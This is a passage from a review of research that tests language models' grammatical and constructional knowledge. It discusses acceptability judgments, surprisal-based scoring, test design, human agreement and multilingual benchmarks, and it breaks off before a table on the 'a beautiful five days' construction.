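Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reanalysed the sentences and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They argued that the question tests both whether a model has learned the patterns of English and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They therefore paired each sentence with one that differed only in the feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. The two GPT-3 models now scored at or near the maximum on everything except centre embedding, where clauses are nested inside one another, and people got only 47 per cent of those sentences right. The lower a sentence's surprisal was compared with its partner's (meaning the model gave it a higher probability), the more often people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the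 two models (−1 would be a perfect match).

Hu and colleagues also questioned the labels. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences of this kind. When "themselves" referred to one person, some participants followed the labels and others accepted every sentence. Hu and colleagues think speakers really differ in which of these sentences they accept, as constructionists would expect.

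In Dentella and colleagues' original study, people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the instructions people had seen, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but the older GPT-3 version. Both GPT-3 models still scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the labels better than people did. This is limited evidence of humanlike judgment, because it puts those two models closer to the linguists who wrote the labels than to ordinary speakers. Dentella and colleagues had also put all their sentences online, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

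Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that the new analysis held people and models to different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the analysis compared the probabilities each model gave to a pair of sentences. They argued that if probability reflects knowledge of grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found for the GPT-3 models sorted only 60 and 58 per cent of the sentences correctly, about the same as when the models were asked to judge the sentences.

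In January 2026, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why a cut-off should fail even for a model with excellent grammar. They treat a sentence as the result of somebody trying to express a message and possibly making an error. The probability of a string of words *s* is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where the sum runs over every possible message *m* and both values of *g*, which records whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically. Suppose, for illustration, that speakers make an error in one sentence out of 100 and that there are 50 equally likely errors to make. Any particular wrong version of a message is then about 5,000 times less probable than the correct version. Two unrelated messages can easily differ by more than that. GPT-2 finds the correct "The moons emerge" more surprising than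 the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people on Earth usually talk about one moon. Within a minimal pair the message is nearly the same, so it cancels out and mostly the error remains.

They checked this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and the models chose the right sentence in about 80 per cent of them. When the researchers pooled the English sentences and drew one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence at random, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75 per cent of the time, even after they corrected for length and word frequency. This answers the argument from cut-offs well, but it only removes a reason for thinking that models lack grammar. The explanation also keeps the assumption that constructionists reject, that every string is either grammatical or not, and allows for degrees only in how likely an error is.

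In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 ordinary sentences and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use a model's internal activity to tell the originals from the copies. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in CoLA and BLiMP better than the model's probabilities did. It did worse than probability when both sentences were grammatical and one was implausible, so it seems to respond more to form than to meaning. A probe trained only on English also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the chance that a grammatical Swedish sentence outscored an ungrammatical one was 83 per cent, against 66 per cent for probability, although probability remained slightly better on Dutch minimal pairs. The models evidently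 contain information about grammaticality that their probabilities obscure, but a probe cannot show whether they use it when they write.

Researchers in 2026 disagree mostly about what to measure. Hu and colleagues assume that current models almost always write grammatical sentences. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) still describes it as unclear whether differences in probability reflect grammaticality or only how likely a sentence is. Prompting also has problems. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (November 2026) warns that a model may favour an answer because of its position in a list, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders.

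### Parsing, inference and logical form

Some tests score the structure or meaning that a model finds in a sentence, not just whether the sentence is acceptable. In dependency parsing, a model links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. For "The rabbit nibbled the carrot", it should link "rabbit" to "nibbled" as its subject, "carrot" to "nibbled" as its object, and each "the" to its noun. Researchers usually take the relations from Universal Dependencies, which uses one set of labels for all languages.

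Weissweiler and colleagues like that the scheme starts from words and takes some account of meaning, but, following Croft, they doubt that subjects and objects are the same thing in every language. They also object to the requirement that each link have a head, the word on which the other depends. "The bigger they come, the harder they fall" has no obvious head, and in conjunctions and many idioms the parts are more like equals. Annotators can settle such cases by convention, and a model can learn the convention, but a model that departs from it has not necessarily misunderstood the English. Even a perfect parse doesn't give the sentence's meaning.

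Natural language inference (NLI) deals with meaning more directly. A model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Anne is more cheerful than Bob" implies "Bob is less cheerful than Anne" and contradicts "Anne is less cheerful than Bob". When Samuel Bowman and colleagues published a large NLI dataset in 2015, they called entailment and contradiction "central to all aspects of natural language meaning".

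Constructionists consider this an exaggeration, because listeners try to make sense of what people say before they look for contradictions. Someone who hears "The boy is depressed but he is not DEPRESSED" concludes that the boy is somewhat depressed. "If it snows, it snows" is logically empty, but people use it to communicate something. A listener who hears that Anne is higher than Bob and Bob is higher than Anne may decide that Bob climbed past Anne halfway through the sentence, or that Bob is high on drugs.

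Weissweiler and colleagues also dispute the rule behind the item about Anne and Bob, which is that if X is more Y than Z, then Z is less Y than X, whatever X, Y and Z are. "Anne is more cheerful than careful" does not imply that careful is less cheerful than Anne. Restricting the rule to cases where X and Z are both people or things would exclude this example, but the rule would then depend on which words fill X and Z.

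They worry mainly about tests that require one answer without any context. They don't reject inference as a subject for tests, and they praise a test of presuppositions (things a sentence takes for granted) in which people gave graded judgments of natural sentences shown with some preceding text. Other researchers have since built NLI items around constructions.

Semantic parsing requires a model to translate a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning. In one common notation, Abstract Meaning Representation, "he described her as a genius" and "his description of her: genius" get the same graph, which contains the event of describing, the man, the woman and the word "genius". This assumes that different wordings can share one meaning. Weissweiler and colleagues point out that the second phrase can also praise the description, perhaps because it was cleverly tactful. They doubt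 that a language often has two ways of saying exactly the same thing in the same context. The notation is reasonable for a program that only has to find out who described whom, but as a measure of understanding it misses a difference that a good reader would notice.

### "Dax twice" and the hedgehog

Compositional generalisation means understanding new combinations of familiar parts. SCAN, a test that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, requires a neural network to turn simple English commands into actions for a simulated robot. Lake and Baroni reasoned that anyone who learns an invented verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". The networks they tested struggled with such combinations.

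Weissweiler and colleagues accept the rule for a robot with a small set of commands, but not for English in general. "Twice" suits actions that have an end, so people rarely say that they "worked twice", though they may say that they "worked twice as hard". To "think twice" is to hesitate, and "going twice" is an auctioneer's phrase. The meaning of a colour word also depends on the phrase it appears in. A green cube is green and a cube, but green tea is closer to yellow, and a green card is a residence permit that gives its holder a path to citizenship.

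These examples show that a speaker has to know a lot besides the rule, but they don't show that the rule is wrong for "jump twice". A network that can't handle "jump twice" has a problem whichever theory of grammar is right.

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, is closer to ordinary English. A model learns to translate sentences such as "The cat loves the girl" and "The hedgehog sees the cat" into logical formulas, and might then have to translate "The girl loves the hedgehog". The test relies on "loves" contributing the same meaning each time, with only the participants changing places. Weissweiler and colleagues question this by comparing "Mosquitoes love the girl" with "The girl loves mosquitoes". The two sentences describe very different kinds of love, and only the first is easy to believe.

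COGS also tests whether models can generalize from "Jane gave the cake to John" to "Jane gave John the cake", and early models did badly on this. Weissweiler and colleagues respond that the two patterns are not interchangeable, and Bresnan's data from telephone conversations support them on how people speak. This is a good reason for a model to be less likely to produce a verb in a pattern where it has never seen that verb. But COGS tests interpretation, and people understand "Explain me this" even though they wouldn't say it. Jane is the giver and John gets the cake in both versions, so a model that confuses these roles is wrong by constructionist standards too.

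Many researchers shared the worry behind these tests. In 2024, McCurdy and colleagues published a survey of 79 natural language processing researchers. 87 per cent thought that language models were not compositional enough, but only 39 per cent believed that explicit symbolic rules were necessary. At least 48 per cent therefore saw the problem but did not think such rules were necessary. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers expected than of what current models can do.

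### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on a fact in the form "A is B" often could not state it as "B is A". They called this the reversal curse and regarded it as a failure of basic logic, since if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A.

Weissweiler and colleagues think models may have learned from ordinary English that seemingly symmetric sentences can't be reversed without changing their meaning. People say "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" to argue for taking mental illness seriously, and the reversed sentence doesn't make that point. Order can matter even with "and", since two things can be "as different as night and day" but a person worries "day and night". But Weissweiler and colleagues allow that it may be reasonable to expect models to reverse knowledge that really is symmetric.

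In a 2025 experiment, Lampinen and colleagues put Berglund's facts in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, instead of training the model on them, and it answered the reversed questions with 100 per cent accuracy. Weissweiler and colleagues take this as evidence that models, like people, can follow a rule when the task calls for one. But the result also counts against their explanation of the reversal curse. If the model had learned from English that "A is B" sentences don't reverse, it should have had trouble reversing them in the prompt too. The result fits better with a problem in how models store facts during training. Training a model to predict B after A makes it more likely to produce B when given A, but may do little to help it produce A when given B. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can look up either half.

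### What rule-based tests are good for

The main argument for rule-based tests is that they separate generalisation from memory. If a tester has just invented the word "dax", a model can't have memorised what "dax twice" means. Templates help in a similar way, by letting a tester change one thing at a time. Weissweiler and colleagues recommend natural sentences from real texts, checked by people for naturalness and presented in varied contexts. These are a better sample of what speakers say, but a model may have seen the same or similar sentences in training.

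People can also follow rules when asked. If told to read "red X" as "an X that is red" for any X, they will do so even for red hair, which is closer to orange. Weissweiler and colleagues warn testers that such instructions determine the result in advance. Test items can also hint at the expected answer. Someone who sees "The cup is green" paired with "The cup is blue" in an inference test will guess that the tester wants "contradiction", although a cup can be both colors.

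The warning applies to conclusions about everyday language. Mathematics, logic and programming require people to apply rules regardless of the words, and a test can reasonably measure that skill as long as nobody presents the result as a measure of English. A test that uses "dax twice" to measure English should first define "dax", because speakers who take it to mean something like "work" or "sleep" may not find the phrase natural either.

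## Writing the test sentences and scoring the answers

Most researchers who build a constructional test choose their constructions from the linguistics literature. Weissweiler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, point out that this biases the sample, because the constructions linguists write about most tend to have strong meanings. A program can instead search a corpus, a large collection of texts, for recurring patterns. One pattern that a research team found this way in 2020 was a pronoun followed by "didn't", a verb and "how", as in "We didn't know how or why". This method finds a great variety of patterns, but no linguist had checked the 2020 list, and some of its patterns may have no meaning of their own.

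### The CoGS corpus

*A Construction Grammar Corpus of Varying Schematicity* (Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) introduces CoGS, a corpus of 524 examples of ten well-described English constructions, with at least 50 for each. The constructions differ in how much of their wording is fixed. In a grouping task that used the corpus, the prompt named a construction, gave one sentence as an example and listed six others, and the model had to pick the three that contained the same construction. Each correct sentence earned a third of a point, so picking at random would score 50 per cent on average.

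| Construction | Example | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Let alone" | "None of these arguments is notably strong, let alone conclusive" | 100% |
| "Much less" | "Haven't even compiled it, much less tested it" | 97% |
| "The X-er, the Y-er" | "The longer this goes on, the worse his odds get" | 96% |
| "Way" pattern | "He whistled his way through the crowd" | 90% |
| Attempt with "at" | "She kicked at the ball" | 99% |
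| Covering or filling with "with" | "They heaped their plates with food" | 85% |
| Resultative | "Firefighters cut the man free" | 62% |
| Motion without an object | "The fly buzzed into the room" | 61% |
| Caused motion | "They laughed the actor off the stage" | 59% |
| Two-object | "She kicked me the ball" | 67% |

The last four constructions have no fixed words, and GPT-4 did much worse on them. So did GPT-3.5, which averaged 54 per cent. Both models are now several generations old, but the test design has a problem that would affect any model. A program that searched for the words "let alone" would get full marks on the first row without any information about their meaning. No such search works for "They laughed the actor off the stage", so the drop in scores comes partly from the loss of this shortcut.

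The prompt also relied on the linguists' names for the constructions. When Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi added one solved example of the task, GPT-4's score on the two-object pattern rose from 67 to 82 per cent, so part of the difficulty was probably understanding the question.

### Finding true instances

Even a fixed phrase can be ambiguous. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) studies four phrases that English speakers use in much the same way: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". The researchers read 100 occurrences of each from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. All 100 cases of "let alone" had this shared use, but only 44 of "much less", 38 of "not to mention" and 31 of "never mind" did. People also use "much less" for plain comparisons, as in "She earns much less than he does",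 and "never mind" to tell someone not to worry.

Correcting for these proportions changes which phrase is more common. The words "much less" occur about 13,200 times per billion words in that corpus, and "let alone" about 8,600 times. After the correction, the "much less" construction occurs between 4,600 and 7,100 times per billion words, and "let alone" is more common. A researcher testing whether models learn frequent constructions first would rank the two wrongly by counting strings.

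Schematic constructions are much harder to find, because they have no fixed words to search for. Bonial and Tayyar Madabushi searched grammatically annotated texts for the right sequence of phrases. A search for a verb followed by two noun phrases finds the two-object pattern in "I called him a cab", but it also finds "I consider him a friend", in which nobody receives anything. Similarly, "They kept the bird alive" looks like a resultative, but the bird was already alive. Two linguists therefore checked every result by hand and discarded any they disagreed about.

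The sentences for the motion patterns came from a corpus whose annotators had marked each verb's participants as either central to its meaning or optional. A destination is central to a verb of motion but optional for a verb like "buzz". Searching for optional destinations therefore finds unusual sentences in which a verb that does not normally describe travel appears in a motion pattern.

The researchers wanted unusual sentences, so they removed examples of the two-object pattern with "give", resultatives with "make", and motion patterns with motion verbs. In these sentences the verb and the pattern mean nearly the same thing, so a model could get the idea of transfer in "She gave him a book" from "give" alone. The decision makes sense, but the remaining combinations are rarer, so the scores should be compared with human judgments.

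Annotated corpora could save future testers much of this work. In *Annotation Scheme for English Argument Structure Constructions Treebank*, Sung and Kyle (2024) marked the sentence patterns in 10,204 English sentences by hand, 5,936 from native speakers and the rest from learners.

### Corpus sentences, templates and model-written sentences

Corpus sentences contain the sort of words people use, but they differ from one another in many ways at once, and some constructions have no close minimal pairs. Many testers therefore write templates with open slots and fill them with words, which can produce sentences nobody would say.

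*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. It took corpus sentences from CoGS and used templates to generate a second sentence from each. For "He hammered the metal flat", one template produced "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", and the model had to label this as contradicting the first sentence. A template can give the answer away, for example if "did not" always goes with "contradiction". To check for this, the study compared the templated sentences with second sentences that people had written freely for the same corpus sentences. The models did better on the freely written ones, so the templates gave them no overall advantage. Some of that difference may be due to the templates' stiff wording, which could hide the effect of a small hint.

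A third option is to have a language model write the sentences. Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, gave GPT-5 templates for nine constructions and had it fill the slots with suitable words. They filtered the output, inspected it by hand and ended up with 43,000 items. Each item has a sentence containing the construction and a follow-up in two versions, only one of which fits:

- "Mary bought Lisa a gift." The one who received the gift is Lisa / Mary.
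- "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma." Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa / Helping Lisa is more difficult than helping Emma.

Ordinary nouns can bias the answer, since "teacher" occurs with "teach" far more often than with "learn". Oba and Sugawara therefore made versions with women's names, men's names and labels such as "Name B". They also swapped the two people, so a model that always chose the first name would be right only half the time. For the pattern with "at", half the items are plain sentences such as "She kicked the ball", so a model that always answered that the outcome was unclear would get those wrong.

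Some of the templates are still poor. The one for motion without an object produces "Mary ran into John", which most English speakers would take to mean that she met him by chance. Oba and Sugawara also ran GPT-5 on the finished test and use its score as an approximate upper limit for the other models. That score may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5 had chosen many of the words in the test.

### Scoring "let alone" against "or"

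Knowledge of the world is harder to control for. In "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", the phrase "let alone" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. But a model could give a high probability to "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" because of what it has learned about rocks, without using "let alone" at all.

An earlier test avoided this with sentences such as "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate", where nothing outside the sentence suggests which crate is heavier. But Fillmore and colleagues argued that "let alone" needs a scale, and colours don't supply one, so a model might fail because the sentence is strange. The items in CxMP about helping Lisa and Emma have the same weakness.

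Scivetti and colleagues kept the rocks and measured how much of the model's preference comes from "let alone". They replaced it with "or", which does not compare the two rocks, and looked at how the probabilities changed. Write S(T | C) for the surprisal of a follow-up T after a first sentence C. The calculation has three steps:

1. Δ(let alone) = S(implausible follow-up | "let alone" sentence) − S(plausible follow-up | "let alone" sentence)
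2. Δ(or) = S(implausible follow-up | "or" sentence) − S(plausible follow-up | "or" sentence)
3. The model gets the item right if Δ(let alone) > Δ(or).

The numbers below are illustrative. The plausible follow-up is "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one", and the implausible one has "harder" instead of "easier".

| First sentence | Plausible follow-up | Implausible follow-up | Δ |
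|---|---|---|---|
| "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one." | 21.0 bits | 25.5 bits | 4.5 bits |
| "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one." | 22.0 bits | 24.5 bits | 2.5 bits |

The plausible follow-up is less surprising in both rows. The 2.5-bit difference after "or" reflects what the model has learned about rocks and the words "easier" and "harder". The difference after "let alone" is 4.5 bits, so the construction adds 2 bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so the odds in favour of the plausible follow-up are four times as high after "let alone" as after "or", and the item counts as correct.

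A second model might have differences of 3.0 bits after "let alone" and 3.4 after "or". It gives the true sentence the higher probability both times, so a simple comparison would count it as correct. Here it gets the item wrong, because its preference for the true sentence is 0.4 bits smaller after "let alone" than after "or".

The accuracy over a set of k items is the share of items that meet the condition in step 3:

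Accuracy = (1/k) × Σ 1[Δ(let alone) > Δ(or)],

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A model on which "let alone" had only random effects would score about 50 per cent.

Subtracting the "or" result removes any constant preference for "easier", which is a more common word than "harder", but it wouldn't remove a bias that "let alone" itself causes. For example, if writers use "let alone" mostly when talking about difficulty, the phrase would make "harder" more likely regardless of which rock comes first. Scivetti and colleagues therefore also included follow-ups such as "Lifting a huge rock is harder than lifting a tiny one", so that "easier" and "harder" are each correct equally often. They balanced the order of the rocks in the same way, in case models favour a follow-up that mentions them in the same order as the first sentence.

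They also reversed the first sentence. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies that tiny rocks are harder to lift, which is false, but English speakers can tell that the sentence implies it. Suppose the false follow-up has 2.5 bits more surprisal than the true one after "or" but only 1 bit more after "let alone". The model still gives the true follow-up a higher probability, but the item counts as correct because "let alone" has shifted the difference 1.5 bits toward the implied follow-up. Success on these reversed items is stronger evidence than success on the ordinary ones, because the construction implies something that contradicts knowledge of the world.

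The method has some weaknesses. A shift of a hundredth of a bit counts as much as a shift of 4 bits. The "or" sentence is a little odd, since someone who can't lift a tiny rock obviously can't lift a huge one, and this may affect what follows. The roughly 3,500 items per construction come from only 198 templates on four scales. Of the templates, 112 concern good and bad, as in "We couldn't cook a bad meal, let alone a great one", and only two concern bright and dim. A single bias can therefore affect the results on many items. That may be why several small models scored well below 50 per cent, which random answers to thousands of independent items would almost never produce.

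Models that fill in blanks need a different calculation because they do not process text from left to right. Scivetti and colleagues hid the word "easier" or "harder" and compared the probabilities of the two words in the gap. They found similar trends when they instead hid each word of the follow-up in turn and added up the log probabilities.

### Human judgments

A test item is only useful if people agree on the answer. Oba and Sugawara had three native speakers judge each of 896 items from CxMP by choosing the more plausible follow-up. The majority chose the intended answer 96.65 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 83.59 per cent of the items. This is good evidence that the intended answers are right, but it does not show that the sentences are good English, because people can choose the better of two follow-ups without finding either natural.

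In *Beyond Memorization*, one researcher assigned the correct answers, and a second and sometimes a third researcher then labelled the same items. The team rewrote the hypotheses until agreement reached 90 per cent. This is a sensible way to remove confusing items, but the 90 per cent is a poor estimate of human ability because part of the agreement comes from the rewriting and the labellers had worked on the test.

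Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, used invented words so that neither people nor models could rely on memory. Four sentences such as "Jim rinsed the glempkit under the tap" showed that a glempkit is a container. In a fifth, Jim "sipped the glempkit", which makes sense only if the word now means the container's contents. The competing option introduced a substance and then had Jim chip it, as though it were a container. Two native speakers chose between the options in 60 such pairs. One chose the option with the sipped container 59 times and the other 54 times, and they agreed on 88.3 per cent of the pairs.

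Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. When two annotators both choose the same option nearly every time, the agreement expected by chance is high, so kappa can be low even though they rarely differ. Bonial and colleagues used a version that always sets chance agreement at 50 per cent, which gives 2 × 0.883 − 1 = 0.77 for their observed agreement of 0.883. Two annotators are enough to confirm that an answer is clear, but too few to show how strongly people in general prefer it, which a tester needs to know if acceptability comes in degrees.

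In their 2026 analysis, Hu and colleagues used published ratings of English and Chinese sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. Some people use the whole scale and others stay near the top, so the researchers converted each rating to a z-score, which is the rating minus that person's average, divided by that person's standard deviation. A 5 is then negative from someone who averages 6 and positive from someone who averages 3. They left out pairs whose sentences did not match in meaning, such as a sentence about falling apples paired with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". For each remaining pair, they compared the difference between the two sentences' average z-scores with the difference between the log probabilities a model gave them. Pairs with a larger difference in human ratings tended to have a larger difference in log probability.

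### Surprisal, forced choice and prompted questions

With the items ready, the tester still has to decide how to get an answer from the model. Surprisal needs no instructions, so it works on any model whose probabilities are available, however small. Because the plain total favours short sentences made of common words, Hu and colleagues discuss a correction called SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

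SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log P₁(s)) / n

Here P(s) is the probability the model gives to the sentence, n is its number of tokens, and P₁(s) is the product of the tokens' frequencies in a large body of text. For example, if a sentence of six tokens has a probability of 2⁻³⁰ and its token frequencies multiply to 2⁻⁶⁶, its SLOR is (−30 + 66) / 6 = 6 bits per token. On average, the context makes each token 2⁶ = 64 times as likely as its frequency alone would. A drawback of dividing by length is that one badly placed word affects the score less in a longer sentence.

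In a forced choice, the model is asked which of two sentences sounds more natural. Bonial and colleagues showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option. Prompted questions are the broadest method and include yes-or-no questions about grammar, the grouping task, and questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

Asking a model a question also tests whether it understands the question, as Hu and colleagues argued about the word "grammatical". Oba and Sugawara make the same point about labels such as "entailment" and "contradiction", which the smallest models often cannot use. Training these models on labelled examples would help, but the tester could no longer tell what they had learned before this training.

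Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, measured how much the choice of method matters. They scored 121,305 minimal pairs from 101 languages in four ways. All the pairs test agreement, such as whether "is" or "are" follows a subject. They tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, and post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The percentages below are averages over all the languages, and guessing would give 50. The first two columns of figures are also averages over six models.

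| Method | Base models | Post-trained models | Llama 3 8B, base | Gemma 4 31B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each sentence on its own | 81.9 | 78.3 | 80.9 | 76.1 |
| The same, after a line in English naming the language | 83.6 | 80.1 | 82.7 | 79.8 |
| The same, after that line in the language itself | 84.0 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 78.1 |
| "Which of the following sentences is grammatically correct?" | 70.1 | 69.6 | 54.5 | 82.3 |

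Llama 3, a model from Meta, scores well when measured by probability but hardly better than chance when asked the question. This fits the view that questions underestimate what models have learned. But for Google's much larger and newer Gemma 4, after post-training, asking the question gives the best score of the four. The usual advice to trust probabilities over questions is therefore safest for small models and base models.

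Part of the gap between base and post-trained models may come from the set-up. Chen and Jumelet gave the sentences to the base models as plain text and to the post-trained models in a chat format, where a bare sentence about somebody's keys is an unusual message.

For some commercial models, testers cannot get the probabilities they need. Oba and Sugawara scored open models by probability and GPT-5 by prompting, so the gap between their scores reflects differences in both model and method. GPT-4o mini does provide the probabilities of its answers, and Bonial and colleagues found that these gave almost the same results as its actual choices between A and B. This agreement is weak support for either method, because both gave the model the same question and the same two options.

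#### When counting hides a preference

Bonial and colleagues also ran into a problem with surprisal. English speakers avoid putting adjectives like "asleep" before a noun. "The asleep cat purred" is odd, while "The cat that was asleep purred" and "The sleeping cat purred" are both fine. In an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, people put adjectives like "asleep" before the noun 20 per cent of the time, and similar adjectives such as "sleeping" 78 per cent of the time. The 58-point gap measures how strongly people avoid phrases like "the asleep cat".

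To get the same measure from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, Bonial and colleagues took the version of each sentence with the lower surprisal as the model's choice. The result was 0 per cent both for "asleep" and its relatives and for "sleeping" and its relatives. Because there was no gap between the two groups, Qwen had not learned the restriction by this measure.

The problem was the measure, which counted only which version in each pair had the lower surprisal. The version with "that was" puts more words before the adjective, which makes the adjective easier to predict, and it had the lower surprisal in nearly every pair, whichever adjective it contained. Suppose that moving "asleep" in front of the noun adds 7 bits and moving "sleeping" there adds 3. The longer version has the lower surprisal both times, so the difference of 4 bits is lost in the count. This is a floor effect, because the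 shorter version almost never has the lower surprisal with either adjective, and the two rates can therefore barely differ.

The restriction appeared when Bonial and colleagues compared the sizes of the penalties. In nats, the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms, the penalty for adjectives like "asleep" was larger than for the others by 2.81 in Qwen (about 4.1 bits) and 3.07 in a base version of Llama (about 4.4 bits). The comparison of "let alone" with "or" is less open to this problem because it subtracts the two surprisals before counting anything. When a test does count choices, a gap of zero means little until someone has checked that the rates are not both near 0% or both near 100%.

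### Tests in other languages

Most constructional tests are in English, and translating them does not produce good tests of other languages. *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples. A French cellist says "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello", because the word-for-word translation of the English, "Je joue le violoncelle", is not acceptable French. German speakers say that water "feels itself cold". In Japanese, the natural way to say "I have a fly in my eye" is closer to "A fly is entering eye". A translated test would put English constructions into the words of another language, and it could lower a model's score for giving the resulting sentences a low probability.

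Translating from English can lose the meaning of a construction. In 2023, Weissweiler, He and colleagues put "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino" into the translation program DeepL and got the German "Sie nieste den Schaum von ihrem Cappuccino", which a reader can take to mean that she sneezed out the foam. Their own translation added "runter", roughly "down", to make clear that the foam left the cup. The Russian translation kept the movement but left out that a sneeze caused it.

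Some researchers have started from the constructions of the language being tested. In 2022, Yu-Hsiang Tseng and colleagues took Mandarin constructions from a linguistic database and looked for examples on a Taiwanese bulletin board. One construction adds 到爆, literally "to the point of exploding", to an adjective, so that "tasty" becomes "incredibly tasty". The researchers marked each word as fixed or variable and measured how well two Chinese models predicted it when it was hidden. The variable words had higher surprisal, as expected if the models had learned which parts are fixed. This is little evidence that the models understood the constructions' meanings, since a model that had only memorised the fixed words would produce the same result. Linguists have also compiled databases of constructions for German, Japanese, Swedish, Russian and Brazilian Portuguese, which could supply similar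 tests.

Nakai and colleagues built CALQUE, a test of 5,583 sentence pairs in English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese, Chinese and Japanese. To find constructions that differ from English, they looked for corrections that native speakers had repeatedly made to the writing of English-speaking learners. They wrote four sentences for each construction. For a French construction, these are natural English, natural French, French that follows the English pattern and English that follows the French pattern. The French pair tests whether a model uses English patterns in French, and the English pair serves as a check.

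Native speakers then compared the two sentences in each pair. They could mark a strong or weak preference for either sentence, or rate the two as equally good. A sixth option was for sentences that are equally good but mean different things, such as "I had lunch" and "I ate at midday". The main test contains only pairs in which speakers preferred the natural sentence.

Nakai and colleagues scored 39 models with SLOR, because the two versions often differ in length and in how common their words are. The models trained mainly on English usually gave the natural English sentence the higher score, but they were much less consistent in the other languages. The error rates probably overstate how often models go wrong in general, because the researchers looked first at patterns on which one small multilingual model had often failed.

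Error rates also can't be compared directly across languages, because native speakers' preferences were not equally strong in each. Nakai and colleagues therefore made one comparison entirely in Japanese, between natural sentences and sentences that followed the patterns of each of the six other languages. Models had the most trouble rejecting the sentences that followed English patterns, which suggests an influence from English in particular. One cause may be the large share of English in the training data. Another may be that Japanese websites contain a lot of text translated from English, in which case some of these sentences would be less unusual in Japanese than native speakers' preferences suggest.

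## Testing whether a model knows a construction's form

A model that has learned the form of "much less", as in "He can't boil an egg, much less cook dinner", should assign that sentence a higher probability than a garbled version of it. It should be able to predict the word "less" when a tester hides it. It should also distinguish the construction from plain comparisons that contain the same two words. A model can pass all three tests without working out that cooking dinner is harder than boiling an egg.

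### Sorting sentences by construction

In the first test of this kind, *CxGBERT*, Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words, to recognize whether two Wikipedia sentences contained the same construction. The constructions were roughly 22,000 patterns that a program had extracted from text, such as a modal verb followed by "be" and a participle ("may be found", "should be shot").

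Before any training on the task, BERT was right 60 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50). After training on 500 example pairs, it reached 86 per cent. Five hundred pairs cannot include even one example of each pattern, so BERT must have had most of the information already. A simpler network trained on the full set of examples reached only 62 per cent, so BERT was probably not just matching similar words. These figures are the best of five runs, so they slightly overstate the typical performance of both networks.

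BERT did badly on the most common patterns, those with more than 10,000 sentences, scoring 55 per cent after 500 examples and 73 per cent after the full training. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues found many patterns among these like "preposition + his", which they doubted a construction grammarian would accept as constructions. The low scores may therefore be due more to the choice of patterns than to a weakness in BERT.

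They also trained new copies of BERT from scratch. BERT learns partly by predicting whether one sentence follows another in a document, so they built artificial documents out of sentences that shared a construction. The model trained on these did about as well on standard language tasks as a copy trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles. They concluded that BERT already picks up constructional information from ordinary text, but the result could also mean that the extra information doesn't help on those tasks.

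### "A beautiful five days"

Later researchers mostly tested a single construction thoroughly, choosing one that linguists had already described. The best-studied example is the pattern in "a beautiful five days". English normally puts the number before the adjective ("five beautiful days") and doesn't allow "a" before a plural noun, but this pattern breaks both rules. It needs the adjective ("a five days" sounds wrong), and it doesn't easily allow adjectives that can only describe things one by one, as in "a blue five pencils". In a large collection of web text it occurs about 24 times per million words, compared with 457 for the usual order. The adjective is nearly always one of quantity, as in "a mere five days" or "a whopping 200 pages".

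*A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments* (Mahowald, 2023) compared GPT-3's ratings of the pattern with people's. The prompt contained eight sentences marked "good" or "bad", followed by the test sentence, and the rating was the probability of the model's next word. On the CoLA sentences, this method matched the official labels 84 per cent of the time, close to the 86 per cent agreement among human annotators.

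The table gives the change in rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with "a beautiful five days":

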